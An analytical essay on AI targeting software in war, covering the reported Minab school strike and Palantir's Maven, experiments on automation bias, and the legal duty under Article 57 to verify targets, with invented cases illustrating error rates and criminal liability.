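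ProPublica reports that on 7 March Trump told reporters, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The evidence strongly suggests otherwise. Munitions experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them, Just Security notes. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

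The fullest description of the causes of the school strike comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes the investigation in detail, but Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and the headline goes further than the findings. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, gives much the same list.

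### How the school became a target

Old intelligence is the best-supported part of the explanation. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains intelligence on foreign armed forces, had labelled the school as a target and passed the information to Central Command, according to a New York Times report summarised by Gizmodo. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the Iranian navy base beside it. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, playground markings and a soccer pitch. The New York Times plausibly suggests that the agency's record stayed out of date because Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's top priorities.

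One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but, Bloomberg reported, logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who chose targets. The Los Angeles Times also reported a missed note and unconnected systems, according to The Decoder. The depot case had the same weakness, but there an outside ministry held the correct information, while in Minab the US military already had it.

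**Accounts of the warnings** differ. Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that, according to the sources, this decision contributed directly to the strike. The officials cited by Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it did not.

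Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in other software, or if they showed only that a record was old and did not identify a contradiction in it. The accounts conflict if CNN's sources meant that Maven itself displayed a warning about this site. The right fix depends on what happened, because staff who override a warning need more time or stricter orders, whereas staff who wait for a warning that the software was never built to give need better training and a better test of the product.

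Accounts conflict most over whether AI recommended the Minab school as a target. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier, in March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that planners would have selected the Minab compound in advance as a deliberate target, and that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets.

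These reports do not necessarily conflict. The compound could have been in the database for years, and Maven could still have recommended it in February 2026. In that case, Maven repeated an earlier mistake. A recommendation based on an old record adds no new evidence, but a hurried officer could mistake it for independent confirmation. Asking only whether humans or AI were to blame overlooks this possibility.

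Retired general David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision and that AI had helped with the targeting. Nothing in the reporting contradicts him.

**The review before the strike was hurried.** The order for an extensive assault came in late February, and staff had much less time to finalize targets than in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on limiting civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. A specialist might have looked at a recent satellite image, which would probably have been enough.

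Several military officials warned against relying too heavily on the software, which they described with the phrase "The computer said to do this," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Decoder. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

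### What the companies and the Pentagon answer

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault for the strike. The first statement fairly describes who maintains the intelligence records. It also means that, in Palantir's view, the company had not agreed to provide the check for stale intelligence that staff relied on Maven to perform.

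After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it does not establish that Palantir's contract required one in February.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). If Anthropic cannot find out how the military used Claude in an attack, it cannot learn from any mistakes Claude made there.

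The Pentagon has said very little. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation, and Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that "we never target civilians", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told lawmakers on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings the same month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

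Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the incident was still under investigation. By 26 November the department had published nothing, so every account of the five failures still relies on anonymous officials and journalists' summaries of what they said. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

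The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has nonetheless tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Expanding the use of AI is a sensible response to old records, because software can compare thousands of target folders with recent satellite images far faster than analysts can. The software would not have found the analyst's 2019 note, however, unless someone had also connected it to the system where the note was stored.

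## Whether human approval keeps the decision human

When reporters asked about AI in the Iran strikes, American officials replied that people had approved them. The Israeli army gave much the same answer about Gaza. Human approval is also the main reason people offer for regulating targeting software more lightly than autonomous weapons.

### The argument from human approval

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

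1. A person makes the final decision to use force.
2. That person can judge the software's recommendation independently.
3. So the software does not decide what to attack, and it does not need the kind of rules that weapons have.

According to an article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli army. Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser to that army, told SIGNAL Media that Gospel is "neither a weapon nor a decision-making system", because commanders may disregard its recommendations. He still thinks it should count as a means of warfare, a category that weapons reviews cover. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a common and less careful version of the argument. People assume that these systems merely assist, so they treat software errors as non-critical and expect human review to correct them.

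The claim that a person makes the final decision is mostly true. No report from Gaza, Somalia or Iran establishes that software launched a strike nobody had approved. But people can only approve or refuse what reaches them. In the case of the depot beside the clinic, the commander could have rejected the strike but could not have chosen to watch the yard for a day first, because that plan was not among the optimiser's recommendations.

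The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests, trained operators and a clear interface for semi-autonomous weapons, even though a person selects every target. Anyone who wants to exempt targeting software from such requirements needs a further reason. The best one is that people have time to catch the software's mistakes before they do harm, whereas nobody can correct a missile in its last seconds. That reason depends on the premise about independent judgement, so this premise matters more than the other.

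### One system, three versions

Suppose an army has a classifier that finds military trucks in drone video. Of every 100 vehicles it labels as army trucks, ten are farmers' lorries. The army could use it in three ways:

- It fires by itself. The label launches the missile.
- It fires after one click. An officer sees the label, a confidence score and a cropped image, and presses a button.
- It fires after a separate check. An analyst who has not seen the score examines other evidence, such as a recent satellite image and the vehicle's route that day. The officer approves the strike only if the analyst also concludes that the vehicle is an army truck.

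The weapons rules distinguish the system that fires by itself from the other two. Adding the button makes the weapon semi-autonomous and removes the need for senior review. The public makes a similar distinction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that support for military AI fell as automation increased, with fully autonomous lethal force receiving the least support in every country.

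The approval button may make very little difference to the farmers. If the officer approves everything, the army hits all ten lorries, as it would without the button. If the officer catches one mistake, the army hits nine. If a separate check caught seven, it would hit three. These catch rates are invented, but the farmers' lives depend on whether somebody looks at evidence that could prove the label wrong, and the weapons rules do not address that. The directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify how much checking is enough.

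Requiring an officer to click to approve each strike still has some value. The officer can stop approving strikes when the software starts labelling ambulances as targets or when a ceasefire begins. The click also slows the rate of fire and lets investigators know who approved each strike. These are good reasons to keep a person in the loop, but the click does little to prevent a single plausible mistake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures.

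A separate check also needs sources other than those behind the recommendation. If Maven's recommendation of the school in Minab came from the outdated record, checking it against that record would only have confirmed the mistake.

### Experiments on trusting and rejecting advice

Psychologists have studied both automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to follow it.

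In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It was an unusually large test at the time. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

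People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with a middling background in AI relied on AI advice the most, with an estimated 25 percent chance of switching, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But these estimates include switches to both correct and incorrect advice, so they measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often they were wrong.

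In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
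| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to targeting because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was correct. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid more attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, switching nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested.

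Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and took the survey three years after the public did. They also got 77 percent of the practice task right, compared with the public's 52 percent.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but their counts appear to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed the participant's initial answer. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of every nine rounds, so about 1,560 easier rounds should have included advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592, so they can hardly have removed the rounds in which the AI agreed. Someone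 who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms.

The same problem makes automation bias look rarer than it is, because people who were already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. The cadets' advantage is probably still real, because they were right more often to begin with, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them, yet it misled them less often.

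*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a series of eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, and each image was marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, which was chosen at random, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

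When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65 percent online, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent after the robot disagreed. A robot that responded only with text on a screen was nearly as persuasive as one with a face and a voice. People who felt less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it, though they were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian."

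These results probably differ largely because of the evidence people had. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the drone simulation, they had only their memory of a mark that had disappeared. An officer who reviews a blurred vehicle on video is somewhere between the two, while one who reviews a person's score without the phone records behind it is closer to the drone simulation. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that writing on the legal duty to verify targets has concentrated on operators' time, knowledge and biases. Their access to evidence deserves at least as much attention.

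*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, used the most realistic system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real military targeting tool. The experiments found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but that more detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

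This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, but it does not establish that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer could approve fewer of the software's proposals than a human analyst's and still approve the wrong ones. According to the abstract, explanations made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, but explanations can also make a mistaken recommendation more convincing. In the depot case, an explanation would have accurately listed the trucks, the night traffic and the intercepted call without mentioning the clinic.

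### From survey tasks to targeting cells

Officers in a real targeting cell have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They have more training, colleagues to consult and usually more than ten seconds to decide. They also know that a mistake could kill someone. But they may have to review recommendations for months, while tired and under pressure from superiors who want more targets.

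The advisers in the aircraft experiments and the drone simulation were also wrong far more often than a useful military system should be. People grow used to a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. So a targeting tool that is right 95 percent of the time could get less scrutiny than the random robot would get from people who had worked with the robot long enough to notice its mistakes.

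Survey tasks are also a poor test of whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues could measure only whether people followed wrong advice. Before the strike in Minab, some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence and failed to act because no alert appeared.

Orders may matter more than individual psychology. An Israeli officer who adopted Lavender's lists because superiors had reportedly approved the practice may have had no automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn give an example from 2003, when failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice had been to favour the automated settings. Training individuals to be more sceptical will not help much if trusting the machine is part of their procedures.

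Dorsey describes two further effects that a short survey is likely to miss. One is anchoring. If software estimates three civilian deaths, a commander may adjust up or down from three even after new information makes the number irrelevant. The other is deskilling, in which commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations lose practice in making such judgements themselves. Longer studies could test for these effects. For example, in *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human ethics adviser for three months.

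The experiments suggest that trained people can resist bad advice when they can see the evidence, and that many people follow such advice when they cannot. The experiments do not provide an error rate for any real targeting cell.

### The arithmetic of volume

Independent judgement takes time. One Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each recommendation in Gaza. At that rate, one person can review 100 recommendations in about 33 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the same 100 would take one person 50 hours, or five people ten hours. If the software starts producing 1,000 recommendations and the army does not hire 45 more reviewers, it must wait longer, spend less time on each recommendation or check a smaller share of them.

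Better accuracy may not make up for this. Suppose a team produces 50 targets by hand and 10 percent of them, or five, are wrong. The army then adopts software that produces 500 targets and halves the error rate to 5 percent, so 25 are wrong. To keep the number of wrong targets at five, the error rate would have to fall to 1 percent.

Hurried review makes the difference larger. If careful reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, one of the original five gets through. If hurried reviewers catch 20 percent, 20 of the 25 get through. The army would then hit 20 times as many wrong targets, even though its new tool is twice as accurate and a human still approves every strike. These catch rates are also invented, but an army could measure its own by slipping known errors into the queue during exercises.

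The comparison holds only if the software adds targets. If the army would have attacked 500 targets anyway, and its analysts would have been wrong about 10 percent of them, the software reduces the number of wrong targets from 50 to 25. The right comparison depends on what limits the number of attacks. If the limit is a shortage of targets, as it apparently was early in the Gaza war, software that finds more targets probably leads to more strikes.

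Shereshevsky raises a related concern about lawful targets. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human team that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. With that many targets, an army can come much closer to causing all the destruction the law allows.

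Approving strikes one at a time does not address this problem, because each approval may be correct. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would show much more restraint without the software.

### What people get wrong without software

Human judgement is not a very high standard. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. If they had trusted the system more, the people on board would have survived. In the drone simulation, participants misidentified more than a quarter of the images before the robot gave any input.

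Staff officers have always filtered what commanders see. If a commander's approval of a target folder that staff prepared counts as a human decision, then approval of one that software prepared arguably does too.

Software can also protect civilians directly, for instance by checking target folders against recent satellite images. Over-reliance is less dangerous with this kind of tool, because an officer who wrongly believes a warning about civilians may delay a strike or lose a target, while one who wrongly believes a target nomination may kill people. The risk with warnings is that staff will ignore them, as sources told CNN happened before Minab.

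Automation could also leave people more time to think. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day US Air Force exercise in which software developed under the Maven Smart System gave targeting teams real-time recommendations, partly to "reduce cognitive load". More generally, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. For instance, software might predict that a yard is a repair depot, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to people nearby.

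This is a good argument for using such software and for employing more people to exercise judgement alongside it. But armies can spend the time they save on extra targets instead, and the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm staff before the school strike in Minab.

The comparison with human error is a weak argument for lighter rules. Tests can measure whether a tool makes fewer mistakes than the staff it assists, so anyone who relies on this claim should want it tested. The analogy between software and staff officers is also limited, because a commander can discipline an officer who hides something.

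### When the software chooses what to look for

Most of the tools discussed so far label, score or rank things in ways that people set up beforehand. Agents built on language models can also plan their own steps and change the plan as they go. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that such agents take over initiative and interpretation, which earlier software largely left to people.

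An older system for combining sensor data follows fixed instructions. It might alert an operator when a vehicle crosses a line, or refer a case to the operator when its confidence score falls below a set level. A commander could instead tell an AI agent in ordinary language that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and ask which one. The agent would divide the request into smaller tasks, choose which cameras and reports to consult, and decide how to treat conflicting evidence and when it had enough evidence to answer. If an image was unclear, it could send another drone without human approval.

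Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful but also weaken human control. *Initiative* lets an agent decide when to gather more evidence and when to involve a person. *Interpretation* lets it work out what a report, an order or even a rule about consulting humans means in a given situation. *Goal-directed behaviour* lets it turn a commander's intention into smaller goals and reorder them, which may alter what the commander meant. *Memory* lets it use past events, so if tree shade once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, the agent might accept lower confidence the next time. If it then treated two apparently identical scenes differently, an observer could not easily tell whether it had used relevant information from past events or made a mistake.

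The classifier in the depot case used a fixed threshold of 0.8. The rule was crude, but an investigator could find it and ask who chose it. An agent might instead use 0.8 for one site and 0.7 for the next, for reasons that no person had considered.

Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must form part of the explanation of why a particular target was struck. Giving final approval is not enough. Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on evidence that the man owned the right kind of gun but withheld a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

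Davidovic considers two other places where human judgement might enter. Developers exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, but the agent's changing goals and memory can take its behaviour far from what they intended. People could supervise the agent while it works, but it would process too much for them to follow, so they would need another AI system to supervise it. They would then be judging whether the supervising system worked properly rather than whether the yard is a depot.

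The prosecutor comparison is a good argument against the claim that a final decision is always meaningful. But the officer who hides the video is human, so the problem predates AI agents. Legal systems also have partial remedies, such as duties to disclose evidence and a defence lawyer who looks for what the police missed. A targeting cell could give an analyst a similar job, with access to the original sources and instructions to look for reasons not to strike.

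For that reason, Davidovic goes too far in concluding that agents which combine battlefield data cannot be compatible with effective human judgement. If an agent nominates the yard and an analyst then checks it against a fresh image that the agent did not choose, the analyst's judgement helps determine what happens next. This is the same separate check as in the three versions of the truck classifier. Agents make such a check harder to design, because nobody knows in advance which evidence they will discard. They also leave analysts less time for each check, because they can produce cases much faster than analysts can investigate them.

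It is unclear how far this has gone in practice. Davidovic mainly uses the example of Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, but notes that there is no public evidence that it is built around a language-model agent. The Pentagon's intention is clear from its January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

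Davidovic regards a ban on such agents as unrealistic and suggests several other measures. Developers could write some controls in ordinary code that the language model does not interpret, such as a fixed point at which the agent must stop and ask. Testers could try to make the agent fail, and could also test it with the people who will use it. Armies could limit how far human judgement may be from the final outcome. Keeping a record of the evidence an agent consulted and rejected would also help, though a busy headquarters would produce a record far too long to read in full, so reviewers would have to examine a sample.

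Davidovic warns that where people cannot judge an agent's work effectively, requiring their approval is "window dressing" that distracts from other safeguards. If that is right, the argument from human approval fails for these systems, because the less an approver can check, the more an army needs to know before deployment how often the software is wrong.

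## Legal duties and responsibility for a wrong strike

An officer who cannot judge how software reached its recommendation still has a legal duty to check the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as a hospital.

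The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Renato Wolf, in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, concludes that customary law probably includes the duty to verify targets, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes that distinction and proportionality also bind the United States as customary law, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions. The main dispute is over how much checking the duty to verify requires.

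### What "feasible" requires

The states that negotiated the Protocol took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, allowing for both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this to mean that a further check is feasible, and so compulsory, if the civilian lives it would save outweigh its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or real targets that escape. The duty is unusual because an army can cite military disadvantage to justify skipping a check, although it cannot do so to justify attacking civilians on purpose.

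Suppose a check would delay strikes but halve the number of civilians whom software wrongly marks as fighters. If 200 of every 1,000 marked people are civilians, the check removes 100 errors. If only ten are, it removes five, and the delay is harder to justify. An army cannot weigh the benefit against the delay without knowing the error rate, so Wolf treats measuring it as the first precaution. An army that has never measured it has little basis for arguing that one more check was not worth the delay.

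Courts judge decisions to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied such a test in 2003 to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb troops besieging Sarajevo. It held that attackers may not target a person when it is unreasonable, in their circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant. To assess proportionality, it considered what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

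The test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not let them accept the software's recommendations without question. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders must therefore assess the reliability of the software as well as the target. A field commander can hardly audit a model, but she can ask for its test results and decline to rely on it if there are none.

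A casualty limit is also not enough to judge proportionality, because an attack that stays below it can still be unlawful if the target has little military value. Dorsey warns that software may reduce the judgement to arithmetic.

Time is the hardest part of feasibility to assess. An officer who has 20 seconds per target may be unable to check more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse. The wording of Article 57 supports this, because the duty falls on people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. Assigning one officer to review 1,000 targets in a shift is a planning decision. The argument is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, for example when troops under fire need artillery within a minute.

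### Whether a score can remove doubt

In an invented case, an army uses software to look for weapons stores in private houses. A plumber keeps pipes in his yard, vans visit at night because the water mains keep failing, and he often phones two customers the army knows are fighters. The software scores his house 82 out of 100. A week earlier, when the target list was running short, a commander had lowered the threshold from 90 to 80. The duty officer sees the score, a cropped picture captioned "possible rocket tubes" and a statement that a second source confirms the finding. She approves the strike after two minutes, and it kills the plumber and three of his relatives.

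Under the Protocol, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. Since July 2023 the Pentagon's manual has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these rules requires certainty. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after assessing the information reasonably available. The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) describes the working standard as "reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate.

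No treaty defines reasonable certainty as a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, favour judging the required certainty by the circumstances, and observe that abstract discussions tend to treat it as a fixed threshold. A commander might reasonably accept more doubt about a launcher about to fire on a city than about a depot that will still be there tomorrow. A fixed cut-off of 80 for every house does not account for that difference.

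Scores also depend on indirect evidence. Wolf explains that soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to enemy forces, and that a uniform is only a sign of this, though usually a very good one. Frequently changing phones is a much weaker sign. Software can combine many weak signs into a stronger one, but some civilians will show all of them, as the plumber did.

When assessing a strike on a house, the relevant error rate is the one for houses with similar scores. Suppose that in the developer's tests, a threshold of 90 marked 100 houses, five of them civilian, and a threshold of 80 marked 200, 40 of them civilian. The average error rate at the lower threshold is 20 percent. But 35 of the 100 houses added by lowering the threshold were civilian, so a house that scores between 80 and 90 has a more than one-in-three chance of being an ordinary home. A score of 82 does not mean an 82 percent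 probability that a house is a military target unless someone has checked that the scores match the actual probabilities.

On those figures, a reasonable commander could not be certain enough to bomb a house based on the score alone. A more reliable score could be enough in principle, since soldiers already rely on imperfect signs and the law does not forbid statistical evidence. The army would need to know the error rate for that range of scores, in that area and at that stage of the war, and would have to take contrary evidence seriously.

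Raising the threshold lets more real targets escape. Wolf gives an illustration in which only one in 100 of the people who match every sign is a civilian, but half of the real targets do not match every sign and so escape. A commander may weigh that loss, within limits. Wolf adds that if the rate of wrong targets is extremely high and reviewers do not correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids even if avoiding it means that more real targets escape.

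### Independent confirmation and better tools

The "second source" in the plumber's case was a report that a fighter's phone had visited his house. It came from the same phone records that had raised his score, so it confirmed nothing. Article 57 does not require two sources, but if an independent check is feasible, reusing the same evidence does not satisfy the duty to verify the target.

Wolf suggests that reviewers use information the software has not used. For example, an analyst might watch drone video of the vans unloading, confirm 90 percent of the real weapons stores and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the civilian homes. Of the 200 marked houses, she would keep 144 real stores and four homes, cutting the error rate from 20 percent to under 3 percent. The army would lose 16 real stores as targets. If she instead checked the phone records, which the software had already used, all 40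 homes could stay on the list.

A check based on independent evidence can still miss errors. Israeli officers reportedly used separate evidence to check that a person marked by Lavender was male, but this could not reveal whether a man had been marked by mistake. According to JUSTICE, the Israeli army uses AI only in the early gathering of intelligence, and later stages include corroboration and legal advisers who verify the facts. Their review is a real safeguard if they can order evidence that is not already in the target folder.

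The duty to verify a target continues after someone has chosen it. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. Wolf uses the case to argue that verification must include finding and identifying the target, because careless identification would undo a careful legal assessment. When software tracks a target by phone, this means checking who is carrying it.

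A military that has a better tool for identifying targets can have a legal duty to use it. The ICTY committee wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. If software can compare a target folder with a fresh satellite image in a few seconds, running it places almost no burden on the operation, and it is hard to see how skipping the comparison before a planned strike could be lawful.

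Forecasting tools have a similar effect. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without a model, a commander might know only that a strike could cause a blackout, but a model may let her estimate how long the power will be out and which hospitals will lose water. Geairon argues that AI creates no new obligations but raises the diligence required under existing ones, because it makes more harm foreseeable. However, if a model's data leaves out improvised repairs or informal supply routes, it can miss harm that a local engineer would have predicted.

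Minab is a strong case for the duty to use available means. Gbele reports that intelligence officers were expected to consult imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when the Defense Intelligence Agency's information was out of date. Journalists later identified the building as a school from open sources, which suggests the military could have done so too. Like the journalists, the staff who entered the building's coordinates knew which building to look at.

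The duty covers only the means an army has available, so a poor army does not have to buy the satellites a richer one uses. Those means include older methods. If analysts working by hand make fewer mistakes than the software, an army needs a good military reason to use the software instead. Wolf points out that AI is not necessarily less accurate. The rule creates a bad incentive not to develop tools for detecting civilians, because an army cannot break the law by failing to use a tool it never developed.

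### Who could answer for the plumber's death

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. The state is responsible for the breach, but convicting an individual also requires proof of what that person did and thought. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) treats the mental state of people who interact with AI as a separate problem from establishing who took part.

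**The approving officer** made the last decision, but she is probably not a war criminal. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the relevant crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. She believed she was attacking a weapons store, and an honest mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. She would be guilty of launching a disproportionate attack only if she knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

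The ICTY applied a test that was easier to meet. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, which broadly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless, but doesn't include carelessness. The ICC's judges have generally read their statute as excluding recklessness. Even on the ICTY's test, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew how unreliable low scores were, and nobody had told her. The case against her would be much stronger if she had recognised that the van belonged to a plumbing company and approved the strike anyway.

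Under US military law, a service member can commit dereliction of duty through neglect, without any intent to harm civilians. The charge would probably be difficult to prove against a service member who followed the procedure her superiors gave her.

**The commander who lowered the threshold** is more exposed to prosecution because he may have known the test results. A prosecutor could charge him with ordering unlawful attacks. The Rome Statute treats people as intending a consequence if they know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. If a commander approves a method that adds targets, and 35 of every 100 added are homes, some of the resulting strikes will almost certainly hit homes.

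His lawyers would answer that he wanted to destroy weapons stores, expected reviewers to remove the errors, and did not know which houses were wrong. That defence might well succeed at the ICC, since knowing that some strikes will hit the wrong targets is different from directing an attack at civilians. It would be a poor defence against a charge based on recklessness. The case against him would depend on proof that he had seen the test results and knew how little checking followed.

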